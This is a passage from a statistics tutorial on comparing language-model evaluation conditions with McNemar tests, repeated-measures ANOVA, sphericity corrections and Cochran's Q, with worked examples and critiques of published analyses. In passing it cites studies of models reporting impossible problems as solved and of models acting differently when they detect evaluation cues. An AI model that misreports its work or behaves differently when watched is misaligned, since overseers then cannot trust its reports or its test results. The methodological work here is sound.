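These corrections rely on large-sample approximations, but the example has only 12 tasks. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level can have false positive rates of 8 to 12%. Kübler and colleagues avoid the approximation. They average each example's runs, then randomly flip the signs of the differences between the two conditions and count how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. In the worked example, seven tasks have a nonzero net difference, which allows 128 combinations of signs. Of these, 22 give a total of at least 12 in either direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.17. Durkalski's p-value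 of 0.10 approximates the same calculation and is slightly too low here.

Kübler and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B model, using a test suite that runs every question 24 times. A plain rerun scored 0.47 points higher than the original, and the one-sided test for a loss of accuracy gave p = 0.76. Limiting the model's context to 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 7.0 points (p = 0.00001). A test that averages the runs first can therefore still detect real losses. Evaluators who prefer a confidence interval can resample whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of single runs. Chandrahas (2026) provides a Python function for this in *evalci*.

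### A published case: 600 robot trials

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) pooled repeated trials this way in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied GR00T-N1.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The intervention added information from VGGT, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images.

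Their main benchmark has eight kinds of job in a simulated kitchen, such as moving an object from the sink to the counter. Each job has five episodes, each with its own kitchen and object to grasp. The researchers ran every episode 15 times with a different random appearance. They entered all 75 trials of each job in one McNemar table, and all 600 trials in another for the overall comparison. They used the exact test when a table had fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected version otherwise.

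Trials can be matched across the two models because the researchers fixed the simulation's random seed, so each trial showed both models the same scene. But the 15 trials of an episode share a kitchen and an object. If the added information helps the robot grasp a ladle in one kitchen, it will probably help in most of that episode's trials, whatever the colors. For a claim about new kitchens and objects, the independent units are the 40 episodes, or the five episodes for a single job.

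A sign-flip test can't give a significant result with only five episodes, just as the exact McNemar test can't with only five discordant tasks. Yet the paper reports p < 0.001 for one version of the model, whose success rate at moving objects from the counter to the sink fell from 93.3% to 76.0%. That p-value is strong evidence of a drop on those five episodes, but much weaker evidence of a drop on the job in general.

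Correcting for clustering usually raises p-values, so it is unlikely to overturn the paper's finding that the intervention made no significant difference after ordinary training (71.7% without it and 69.7% with it, p = 0.40). It is more likely to overturn the claims of improvement. With a single camera, the success rate rose from 17.2% to 21.5%, which the paper calls significant at p < 0.05. If the intraclass correlation within episodes were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, and the result would stay significant after correction only if the pooled p-value were below about 0.011.

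Durkalski's test needs only the net change in each cluster, so a reader can apply it to the success rates published for the eight jobs. When both versions of the model had extra training on all eight, the intervention raised the average from 72.2% to 75.2%, with a pooled p-value of 0.17. The net changes were 1, 0, −8, −4, −1, 5, 11 and 14 successes out of 75. Dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares gives 18²/424 = 0.76, so p = 0.38. Because this treats each job as a cluster, it tests whether the effect generalizes to other kinds of job, not to other kitchens.

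The p-values also don't account for selection. Yang and colleagues tested each model at 15 points during training and reported its best success rate. In a separate check without fixed noise in the robot's movements, they repeated a 50-trial experiment ten times with one unchanged model, and its success rate ranged from 12% to 28%. The best of 15 scores is therefore likely to be partly due to luck for both models in a comparison.

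The researchers could have done a better analysis without more trials. They could have chosen the training point using separate trials, counted each episode's successes out of 15 with and without the intervention, and tested the 40 differences. Publishing those 80 counts would let readers run the same test.

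## How does repeated-measures ANOVA compare the conditions?

In the worked example, a test on the 12 per-task changes in pass rate gave a p-value of about 0.10. That test is the simplest case of repeated-measures ANOVA, which can compare any number of conditions. Psychologists did much to develop the method, for experiments that measure the same people several times, such as before, during and after therapy. In a language model evaluation, tasks take the place of people. Each task has one score per condition, usually its pass rate, and the analysis compares the conditions within each task.

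When people are tested under several conditions, the order of the conditions matters, because someone who has solved a puzzle once will probably be faster the second time. *Repeated measures*, a set of course notes on experimental design, describes the usual remedy, *counterbalancing*. With three conditions, the researcher divides people as equally as possible among the six possible orders. A language model normally starts each run afresh, so order matters only if something carries over between runs, such as a file that an agent left behind.

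### Splitting the variation into parts

Let $y_{ij}$ be the number of runs that the model passes on task *i* under condition *j*. Repeated-measures ANOVA describes each score as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_j + \beta_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the condition, $\beta_i$ is how much easier or harder the task is than average, and the *residual* $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains.

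In the worked example, the overall mean is 2.58 passes out of five. The baseline mean is 0.5 below it and the tool mean is 0.5 above it. Task 9 averages 4.5 passes, so the equation predicts 4 at baseline and 5 with the tool. The actual results were the same, so both residuals are zero. Task 4 averages 2.5 passes, so the equation predicts 2 and 3. The actual results were 0 and 5, which leaves residuals of −2 and +2. A task has large residuals when the tool changed its result by much more or much less than the average change of one pass.

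ANOVA measures the size of each part by a *sum of squares*. The squared distances of all 24 scores from the overall mean add up to 97.83. The condition's share is

$$SS_{\text{condition}} = n\sum_j (\bar y_j - \bar y)^2 = 12 \times (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 6.$$

The same calculation with the 12 task means gives 70.83 after multiplying by two, because each task has two scores. The remaining 21 is the residual.

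| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 6.00 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Task | 70.83 | 11 | 6.44 |
| Residual | 21.00 | 11 | 1.91 |
| Total | 97.83 | 23 | |

The *degrees of freedom* are the number of values that can vary independently. The two condition effects have to sum to zero, so either one determines the other, which leaves one degree of freedom. Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a *mean square*, and the test statistic is a ratio of two mean squares:

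$$F = \frac{MS_{\text{condition}}}{MS_{\text{residual}}} = \frac{6.00}{1.91} = 3.14.$$

If the tool has no average effect, both mean squares estimate the same variance, and with these degrees of freedom *F* averages a little over 1. The result, *F*(1,11) = 3.14, has a p-value of 0.10. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom of the two mean squares. *F* would have to exceed 4.84 for the p-value to be below 0.05. Using pass rates instead of numbers of passes would divide every sum of squares by 25 and leave *F* unchanged.

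The estimated effect is a gain of 0.20 in pass rate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.45. The interval uses a multiplier of 2.20 instead of 1.96 because 12 tasks give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

Differences in difficulty between tasks make up 72% of the total variation, and repeated-measures ANOVA removes them before testing the tool's effect. An ordinary ANOVA ignores which scores belong to the same task, so it would leave these differences in the denominator of *F*, giving F(1,22) = 1.44 and a p-value of 0.24. *Repeated-Measures Designs*, a textbook chapter, shows a similar reduction in *F* with invented data on nine people who recorded their headaches for five weeks, before and during relaxation training. The repeated-measures analysis gives an *F* of 85 for the differences between weeks, but the same numbers from five separate groups would give an *F* of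 about 34.

### With two conditions, the result is a paired t-test

The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error. In the worked example, the average gain is 1 pass, with a standard error of 0.564, so *t* is 1.77. Squaring *t* gives 3.14, the value of *F*.

This is true of any two conditions. A task's two residuals are plus and minus half of the distance between its difference $d_i$ and the average difference $\bar d$. The residual sum of squares is therefore $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2$. The condition sum of squares is $\frac{1}{2}n\bar d^2$, and the halves cancel:

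$$F = \frac{n\bar d^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2/(n-1)} = t^2.$$

Mandujano Reyes (2026) points out in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that the standard error in this t-test is the paired one Miller recommends for comparing two models. An evaluator with a single intervention gains nothing by running an ANOVA, because the t-test gives the same p-value and also keeps the sign of the effect, which squaring t removes.

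### Which error term is right?

The *error term* is the variance in the denominator of *F*, against which the test judges the difference between conditions. Repeated runs offer two candidates. *Run variance* is the variation between runs of one task under one condition. The other candidate is the condition-by-task variation, which measures how much the tool's effect differs from task to task. An equation for single runs has a term for each:

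$$y_{ijr} = \mu + \alpha_j + \beta_i + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijr},$$

where *r* numbers the runs, $\gamma_{ij}$ is the part of the effect that is specific to task *i*, and $\varepsilon_{ijr}$ is the chance variation of one run.

The denominator has to match the numerator when the intervention has no average effect, because otherwise *F* would be large even then. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the mean squares estimate these quantities:

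| Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Condition | run variance + *K* × variance of γ + a term for the average effect |
| Condition by task | run variance + *K* × variance of γ |
| Runs | run variance |

If the tool has no average effect, the top and middle rows have the same expected mean square. The condition-by-task mean square is therefore the right denominator for the F-ratio when the claim is about new tasks. Run variance is too small because it leaves out the chance that the sampled tasks happen to suit the tool.

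Wang gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to a given question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Run variance is zero, so a test with run variance as its error term would divide by zero and treat the two-point lead as certain, even though the order could easily reverse with another 100 questions. Wang also criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench for using only run variance in their confidence intervals.

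Biologists have argued about the same point. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* discusses an experiment in which each mouse receives each of two treatments twice and is measured after each treatment. Lazic and colleagues had counted a mouse's four measurements as independent. The paper objects that the measurements share the mouse's genetics, age and environment. Ignoring this can produce too many false positives when the claim extends beyond that mouse. The objection doesn't apply if the claim is only about how that mouse responds.

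Run variance is the right error term for an evaluator who cares only about the 12 tasks in the worked example. It gives F(1,96) = 11.08 (p = 0.001).

### Twelve averages or 120 rows?

An evaluator can give the software either one average per task and condition or a separate row for each run. *Repeated measures* lists averaging as the first option. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends it for experiments such as testing ten rats on three consecutive days. Averaging leaves one value per rat, so an ordinary t-test or ANOVA is valid.

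With equal numbers of runs, averaging them doesn't change the result of a test about new tasks. In the worked example, the 120 single runs give a condition mean square of 1.2 and a condition-by-task mean square of 0.382, and their ratio is again 3.14. Averaging removes only the separate estimate of run variance, which this test doesn't use but which is useful for planning and for checking whether the effect varies between tasks. Here the condition-by-task mean square is 3.5 times the run mean square, far more than chance would usually produce if the tool helped every task equally.

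The danger of using all 120 rows is that the software may choose the wrong denominator. These are the results for the same data with four different error terms:

| Error term | Mean square | Degrees of freedom | *F* | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition by task | 0.382 | 11 | 3.14 | 0.10 |
| Runs | 0.108 | 96 | 11.08 | 0.001 |
| Both combined | 0.136 | 107 | 8.79 | 0.004 |
| Everything except the condition | 0.244 | 118 | 4.92 | 0.03 |

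The "both combined" row is easy to produce by mistake, because a general regression program gives it when the user enters the condition and the task but not their interaction. The program then puts the condition-by-task variation into the residual, where the much more numerous runs dilute it. A *mixed model*, a regression in which some effects are random draws from a population, gives the same *F* here if its only random effect is a separate starting level for each task. The user also has to let the tool's effect vary between tasks. Mandujano Reyes leaves out this varying effect, which is harmless with one answer per question but would be a mistake with several.

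The repeated-measures function in statsmodels, a Python library, prevents this problem by stopping with an error if a task has several rows under the same condition, unless the user specifies how to combine them. It can average the rows, but it doesn't account for the fact that an average of ten runs is more precise than an average of five.

The degrees of freedom in the output are a quick way to check whether the software has counted repeated runs as separate tasks. For a claim about new tasks with two conditions, the denominator degrees of freedom should equal the number of tasks minus one, so they should be 11 in the worked example. Kübler and colleagues mention that in fall 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the 30 mathematics problems of AIME25 ten times per model. A comparison of two models would have 600 rows but should have only 29 denominator degrees of freedom. If the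 software reports more than 500, it has counted runs as tasks.

### How closely is this related to McNemar's test?

With one run per task, each difference $d_i$ is 1, 0 or −1. The differences sum to *c* − *b*, and their squares sum to *b* + *c*. McNemar's uncorrected statistic, here called *X*, is therefore

$$X = \frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

The *F* statistic uses the same two sums. Writing out the variance in the formula for *t*² gives

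$$F = \frac{(n-1)\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i d_i^2 - \left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2},$$

and dividing the top and bottom by $\sum_i d_i^2$ leaves

$$F = \frac{(n-1)\,X}{n - X}.$$

In run 1, *X* was 1.8, so *F* is 11 × 1.8/10.2 = 1.94. The derivation doesn't require the differences to be whole numbers, so it also works for pass rates, where *X* becomes Durkalski's statistic for clustered pairs. With all five runs, *X* was 2.67 and the formula gives 11 × 2.67/9.33 = 3.14, which matches the ANOVA result.

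| Data | *X* | p from *X* | *F* | p from *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 only | 1.80 | 0.18 | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| Run 2 only | 6.00 | 0.014 | 11.00 | 0.007 |
| All five runs | 2.67 | 0.10 | 3.14 | 0.10 |

The two statistics differ only in how they measure the spread of the differences. McNemar's test measures it around zero, the average if the null hypothesis is true, while the t-test measures it around the observed average. Wang makes the same comparison for the sign test, another name for McNemar's exact test, and finds that the sign test's variance is never smaller than the one estimated from the observed differences. The two variances are close unless the lead is large compared with the number of disagreements.

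For a given number of tasks, *F* increases with *X*, so the two tests can disagree only because their cut-offs differ. McNemar's uncorrected test is significant at the 0.05 level when *X* exceeds 3.84. The F-test is significant at that level when *X* exceeds 3.67 with 12 tasks, or 3.82 with 100 tasks. This close relationship helps explain why *F* tests on pass/fail data work better than one might expect. *A New Look at Treatment Differences* (1972) cites earlier findings that these tests have "much practical merit" with regard to false positives.

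The F-test's p-values can still be too small in small, lopsided samples. In run 2, where the tool gained six tasks and lost none, the F-test gives a p-value of 0.007, compared with 0.031 from the exact McNemar test. If the tool had gained all 12 tasks, the differences would not vary and *F* would be infinite, whereas the exact p-value would be 0.0005. With one run per task, the mid-p version of McNemar's test is better than ANOVA because it uses the actual distribution of the counts.

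McNemar's test and repeated-measures ANOVA lead to nearly the same conclusion when given the same per-task differences, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of data. The pooled McNemar tests gave much lower p-values than the ANOVA because pooling treated 60 pairs of runs as independent, not because McNemar's test is more powerful. An evaluator with five runs per task should use all of them, with either the ANOVA or a clustered McNemar test.

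### Three or more conditions

Suppose the evaluator also tests a new system prompt, so that each task has a score at baseline, with the tool and with the prompt. The equation stays the same, with three condition effects instead of two. For *J* conditions, *F* has *J* − 1 and (*n* − 1)(*J* − 1) degrees of freedom, or 2 and 22 for three conditions and 12 tasks. The null hypothesis is now that all the conditions have the same average. A test of this kind is an *omnibus test*. A significant result means that at least one condition differs from another, but doesn't identify which. (With three or more conditions the test also needs an assumption about the variances of the differences, sphericity.)

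Testing every pair of conditions separately produces too many false positives. Four conditions make six pairs and seven make 21, and each test has its own 5% chance of a false positive. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests. For six independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. These are the shares of simulations with at least one false positive:

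| Method | Family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
| Six pairwise tests without correction | 19.2% |
| Six pairwise tests with the Bonferroni correction | 4.2% |
| Repeated-measures ANOVA (one omnibus test) | 5.2% |

The uncorrected rate is below 26% because the six comparisons overlap. If one model scores high by chance, it looks better than all three others at once. Mandujano Reyes attributes the gap to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. This seems to be a mistake, because the overlap gives a rate of about 20% in large samples whatever the correlation is.

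The problem is an old one in machine learning. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed papers from five years of a leading conference and complained that many otherwise excellent ones drew their conclusions from a matrix of McNemar tests on all pairs. He describes several corrections for use after an omnibus test:

- Tukey's test compares every pair of conditions. It allows for the overlap between pairs, so it is usually less strict than Bonferroni.
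- Dunnett's test compares each condition only with a control, such as the baseline.
- Holm's method works with any set of p-values. With 15 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni.

These corrections are necessary even when the omnibus test is significant, because that test limits false positives only when all the conditions are equal. If a Python tool helps a lot and three new prompts do nothing, the omnibus test will nearly always be significant, and uncorrected comparisons among the prompts and the baseline would then produce too many false positives. An evaluator who plans to use Bonferroni or Holm doesn't need to run the omnibus test first, because those methods already control the family-wise error rate.

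Making fewer comparisons increases power. Demšar compared four versions of a program that builds decision trees, one untuned and three tuned, on 14 datasets. He used the Friedman test, a relative of repeated-measures ANOVA that replaces the scores with ranks. The omnibus test was significant, but when he compared all six pairs, none differed significantly. Two versions' average ranks had to differ by 1.25, and the largest difference was 1.18. When he compared only the tuned versions with the untuned one, the threshold fell to 1.16, and one tuned version was significantly better. An evaluator who wants to know which interventions beat the baseline should therefore plan only those comparisons.

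### The pass/fail version for several conditions

*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions with one run each. Binghamton University's *Cochran's Q Test* describes it as the counterpart of repeated-measures ANOVA for outcomes with two values, and notes that with two conditions it is the same as McNemar's test without the continuity correction. The link with *F* extends too:

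$$F = \frac{(n-1)\,Q}{n(J-1) - Q}.$$

With *J* = 2, this is the formula for McNemar's statistic again. Tate and Brown (1970), in *Note on the cochran Q test*, stress that tasks with the same result in every condition affect *F* but not *Q*. Such tasks increase *n* in the formula. If run 1 had included 1,188 more tasks on which the conditions agreed, *X* would still have been 1.80, but *F* would have fallen from 1.94 to 1.80.

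Recent evaluations often combine Cochran's *Q* with McNemar tests. *CodeAssay* (2026) compares seven models on 185 programming tasks, first with *Q* and then with exact McNemar tests on all 21 pairs, using Holm's correction. It also compares two prompts within each model and corrects those seven tests as a separate family. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) uses the same two tests to compare models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) is closer to a study of interventions, since it compares how often a model refuses the same requests under five cues. It runs Cochran's *Q* for each of four models in six languages and applies Holm's correction to the resulting 24 tests, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

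Evaluators have to decide which tests belong to the same family before they see the results. Splitting the tests into small families weakens the correction, and putting all of them into one family can make real effects hard to detect. A sensible family is the set of comparisons that support one claim, such as "at least one of these prompts improves the model".

### Six models on 1,497 questions

Mandujano Reyes also applied repeated-measures ANOVA to real results from six open-weight models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters. The models had answered the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. The conditions here are the models, but the calculation would be the same for one model with six different prompts.

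The omnibus test in the repeated-measures ANOVA, which groups answers by question, gave F(5,7480) = 4.45 and p = 0.0005. An ordinary ANOVA, which ignores this grouping, gave F(5,8976) = 2.90 and p = 0.013. Both results are significant, but the evidence is much stronger when the analysis removes differences in difficulty between questions.

Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction. Three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction, with differences of 5.3, 4.0 and 3.8 points. The other two differed by 3.7 and 3.3 points, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.010. Either result would look convincing as a single planned comparison, but the Bonferroni cut-off for 15 comparisons is 0.0033.

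The third significant pair is borderline. Its p-value was just below the cut-off in the paired test, but just above it, at 0.0034, in a mixed model. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign that a ranking can be fragile. Tukey's correction, applied to the same mixed model, gives this pair an adjusted p-value of 0.040, so all three differences remain significant with that method too.

For pass/fail scores, the Friedman test with the usual correction for ties is identical to Cochran's *Q*, so the formula above converts its chi-square into the ANOVA's *F*. Mandujano Reyes recommends the Friedman test as a check on the ANOVA for such scores and reports close agreement, with a chi-square of 22.2. Putting 22.2 into the formula gives 1,496 × 22.2/(1,497 × 5 − 22.2) = 4.45, which is the ANOVA's *F*. Because the two tests had to agree, the check adds no evidence that the ANOVA is reliable.

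A more serious problem was that Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model that grouped the questions by their 14 subjects but had no term for the individual question. The analysis therefore did not match answers to the same question, and the standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired figure. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error to 1.30 points and raised *F* from 3.07 to 4.45.

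This corrected version still doesn't allow for models with different strengths in different subjects. Its subject term describes how hard a subject is for all six models overall. That difficulty cancels out when the analysis compares the models, so *F* is the same as in the ANOVA without subjects. For a claim about new subjects, the error term would have to include how much the differences between models vary from subject to subject, as in Kotawala's analysis of the same benchmark.

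## What does repeated-measures ANOVA assume, and do pass rates meet it?

The p-value of 0.10 for the worked example depends on the assumption that the 12 changes in pass rate are independent and come from a normal distribution. The standard calculation also needs a score for every task under every condition, and with three or more conditions it assumes sphericity. Pass rates never meet all of these assumptions exactly, but some violations hardly matter.

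Dependence between tasks is the most serious violation of the test's assumptions, and averaging the five runs of each task doesn't remove it. If several tasks come from each code repository, the evaluator can also average the tasks' pass rates within each repository and treat the repository as one unit.

### Do the scores have to be normal?

With two conditions, the test uses only the differences between them, so the differences should be roughly normal, but the raw scores don't have to be. With five runs per condition, a difference can take only 11 values, from −100 to +100 points in steps of 20. In the worked example, five of the 12 differences are exactly zero, and the large gains on tasks 4, 5 and 6 stretch the distribution to one side. Its *skewness*, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution, is about 1.0.

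ANOVA tolerates this much skewness well. In *Non-normal Data in Repeated Measures ANOVA*, Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023) simulated designs with 3 to 8 conditions and 10 to 300 participants, drawing the scores from 20 distributions. As long as sphericity held, neither the false positive rate nor the power got worse, even with a skewness of 2.3.

If the tool changes no task's probability of passing, each task's two pass rates have the same distribution. A difference of +20 points is then exactly as likely as one of −20, so the differences are symmetric around zero. Skewness comes from real effects on some of the tasks, so it matters mainly for the confidence interval and for testing the null hypothesis that gains on some tasks balance losses on others.

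Tasks at the floor or ceiling are a bigger problem. The model failed tasks 1 and 2 in every run and passed tasks 11 and 12 in every run, with and without the tool. If the benchmark had 88 more tasks like these four, the average gain would fall from 20 points to 2.4, but *F* would fall only from 3.14 to 2.71 and the p-value would stay at about 0.10. The skewness would rise to 5.2, well beyond 2.3, and all the evidence would still come from the same seven tasks out of 100. An evaluator should therefore count the tasks whose pass rate changed before relying on the normal approximation.

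### Run variance depends on the pass rate

ANOVA assumes that chance variation is equally large for every combination of task and condition. Pass rates can't meet this assumption, because their chance variation depends on the true probability of passing. With five runs, the standard error is 22 points if that probability is 50%, about 10 points at 95%, and zero at 100%. In the worked example, all five runs agreed in 13 of the 24 combinations.

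This does little harm to a test about new tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the differences for stable and unstable tasks come from one population, and mixing them only makes the distribution less normal. A test about these 12 tasks alone uses the average of the 24 run variances, which is correct for an average effect when every task has the same number of runs.

The assumption of equal run variance gives the wrong standard errors for single tasks. Pooling the variance gives every task's change a standard error of about 21 percentage points. That is too small for tasks the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, such as task 7, and far too large for tasks it nearly always passes.

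### Sphericity

Sphericity means that the variance of the differences between two conditions is the same for every pair of conditions. With two conditions there is only one pair, so the assumption can't fail. With three conditions there are three pairs, and their variances can differ widely. This is likely in language model evaluations, where two similar prompts may give nearly the same results while adding a tool changes many of them.

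As an extreme example, suppose the evaluator adds an exact copy of the baseline results to the worked example as a third condition. The copy adds no information, and *F* stays at 3.14. But the degrees of freedom double from 1 and 11 to 2 and 22, so the p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

The usual remedy is to multiply both degrees of freedom by a factor ε (epsilon). It equals 1 when sphericity holds and can fall as low as 1/(*J* − 1) for *J* conditions. The *Greenhouse-Geisser* correction estimates ε from the variances and covariances of the scores. For three conditions, the estimate depends only on the variances $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ of the three sets of differences:

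$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{(v_1+v_2+v_3)^2}{6\,(v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2) - (v_1+v_2+v_3)^2}.$$

The correction factor is 1 when the differences between conditions have equal variances. In the example with the copied baseline, one variance is zero and the other two are equal, so the factor is 0.5. The correction brings the degrees of freedom back to 1 and 11 and the p-value back to 0.10.

Now suppose the third condition is a new system prompt, with which the model passes one fewer time than at baseline on each of tasks 5, 8 and 12 and the same number of times on every other task. The differences in number of passes have a variance of 3.82 between tool and baseline, 4.02 between tool and prompt, and 0.20 between prompt and baseline.

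| Third condition | *F* | Estimated ε | Uncorrected p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exact copy of the baseline | 3.14 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| New system prompt | 3.92 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 0.07 |

With the prompt added, the uncorrected test gives a significant result and the corrected test does not.

The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate tends to be too low when the true ε is close to 1. The *Huynh-Feldt* correction adjusts it upward:

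$$\tilde\varepsilon = \frac{n(J-1)\,\hat\varepsilon - 2}{(J-1)\left[\,n - 1 - (J-1)\,\hat\varepsilon\,\right]},$$

with any result above 1 set to 1. For the system prompt it gives 0.55 instead of 0.54, and the p-value is still about 0.07.

Textbooks and simulation studies have long disagreed about which correction is better. *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* (Blanca, Arnau and colleagues, 2023) compared them in 437 settings with 3, 4 or 6 conditions and 10 to 300 participants, simulating each 10,000 times. The uncorrected test's false positive rate exceeded 7.5% whenever ε was below 0.70, regardless of sample size. Both corrections kept the rate between 2.5% and 7.5% in every setting.

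The two corrections differed under a stricter standard, which required a false-positive rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. When ε was 0.50, Greenhouse-Geisser met this standard in 92% of settings and Huynh-Feldt in 84%. When ε was 0.80, Greenhouse-Geisser met it in 72% and Huynh-Feldt in 90%. If the two corrections lead to different conclusions, Blanca and colleagues recommend Greenhouse-Geisser when the estimated ε is below 0.60 and Huynh-Feldt otherwise. All of these simulations used normally distributed data, so the exact percentages may not apply to pass rates.

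Many researchers first run Mauchly's test of sphericity and apply a correction only if the result is significant. Blanca and colleagues cite evidence that Mauchly's test misses small violations and has the wrong false positive rate when the data aren't normal. Always applying a correction seems simpler and safer, since it changes little when sphericity holds.

An evaluator who plans only pairwise comparisons can avoid the problem, because each paired t-test uses the variance of its own differences. In the example with the system prompt, the p-values are 0.10 for tool against baseline, 0.054 for tool against prompt and 0.08 for prompt against baseline. None is significant even before Holm's correction, so the uncorrected omnibus p-value of 0.035 would have been misleading.

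### The dispute over ANOVA for pass/fail data

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether ANOVA suits outcomes with two values. In 1970, Lunney simulated ANOVA on scores of 0 and 1 in groups of equal size. He found it acceptable with at least 20 degrees of freedom for error if the rarer outcome made up at least 20% of the results, and with at least 40 if it made up less. Run 1 of the worked example has 11 degrees of freedom, too few in either case. Lunney did not test repeated-measures designs, but *A New Look at Treatment Differences* cites similarly favorable results for them.

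Jaeger (2008), in *Categorical data analysis*, made the best-known case against using ANOVA on proportions such as pass rates. He recommended logistic regression, which models the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of passing. The odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, so a pass rate of 75% means odds of 3. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and converting them back always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

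ANOVA doesn't limit its predictions to possible values. In the worked example, its equation predicts −0.5 passes out of five for task 1 at baseline and 5.5 for task 11 with the tool. Confidence intervals can also include impossible values. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, which follows Jaeger's advice, gives the example of a mean accuracy of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%. These impossible values matter when predicting the result on a particular task, but they don't affect the estimated average gain of 20 points, which is the difference between two observed averages.

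Jaeger's other, more serious objection is that ANOVA can show *interactions* that aren't real. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another. Evaluators claim one when they say that a tool helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

His example was an experiment testing 24 children's understanding of Hebrew relative clauses. *Engaging the stats-for-psycholinguistics literature*, a worked exercise in R, repeats his analysis. Replacing a full noun with a pronoun raised accuracy from 68.9% to 84.3% on one type of clause and from 89.6% to 95.7% on an easier type. For the interaction between clause type and pronoun use, ANOVA gave a p-value of 0.005 with the child as the unit of analysis and 0.016 with the test item as the unit. Applying the arcsine transformation, a traditional way to make the variance of proportions more equal, gave 0.008. An ordinary logistic regression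 gave 0.92.

The two methods disagree because they measure the pronoun's effect on different scales. The pronoun raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on the harder clauses and 6 on the easier ones. But it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.4 on the harder clauses and 2.6 on the easier ones, so the effects were almost equal in log-odds.

The same thing would happen with an intervention that tripled the odds of passing every task, a shift of 1.1 in log-odds:

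| Pass rate at baseline | With the intervention | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

With enough data, an ANOVA would correctly show that this intervention helps medium tasks more than easy ones, and a logistic regression would also be correct in showing the same effect at every difficulty. Percentage points are the right measure for a user who wants to know how many more tasks the model will pass. Someone who cares about failures might notice that the intervention removes almost two thirds of them when the pass rate starts at 90%.

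"Spurious" therefore seems too strong a word for Jaeger's interaction, since the pronoun did raise accuracy by different amounts. The exercise's argument for the word is that the standard errors differ between conditions, which violates an assumption of ANOVA. Unequal standard errors can distort a p-value, but they don't change the 9-point gap between the two effects. Evaluators who claim that an intervention works better on some kinds of task should report the pass rates and name the scale.

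A logistic model can also give a significant interaction where ANOVA does not. Singmann (2025), in *Analysis of Accuracy Data using ANOVA and binomial GLMMs*, analyzes an experiment in which 253 people named the colors of printed words after either an easy or a demanding task. People make more mistakes when the word and its color differ, as when "red" is printed in blue. The interaction is the difference in the size of this effect between the two tasks. ANOVA gave p = 0.76 for it, and a logistic mixed model gave p = 0.04. The mixed model estimated that a mismatch lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points after the easy task and 7.4 after the demanding one. Because accuracy was close to 100%, these similar drops corresponded to odds ratios of 6.2 and 5.0. The interaction was not significant when Singmann added 132 people from a second experiment.

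Later defenders of linear methods have focused on average effects. Gomila (2021), in *Logistic or linear?*, proved that linear regression gives unbiased estimates of the average effect of an experimental treatment on a binary outcome, and illustrated this with data from 24,191 students in 56 schools. He also argued that readers understand percentage points better than odds ratios. Andrew Gelman disagreed with Gomila's general recommendation of linear regression in *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes* (2020), a response to an early version of the paper. He prefers logistic regression, especially for sparse data, but thinks the choice often makes little difference. He suggests that researchers who favor linear regression fit both models, convert the logistic result into an average difference in probability, and look more closely at the data if the two disagree.

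Gomila's argument seems sufficient for an evaluator who wants the average gain from one intervention on shared tasks, because that gain is the average difference in pass rate, which ANOVA estimates without bias. Jaeger's warning applies to interactions, particularly when some pass rates are close to 0 or 100%.

### Cochran's Q and Friedman's test

Before logistic models were easy to fit, researchers who distrusted ANOVA had two classical substitutes. The first is Cochran's *Q*, the extension of McNemar's test to several conditions. If $C_j$ is the number of tasks passed under condition *j*, $R_i$ the number of conditions under which the model passed task *i*, and *N* the total number of passes, then

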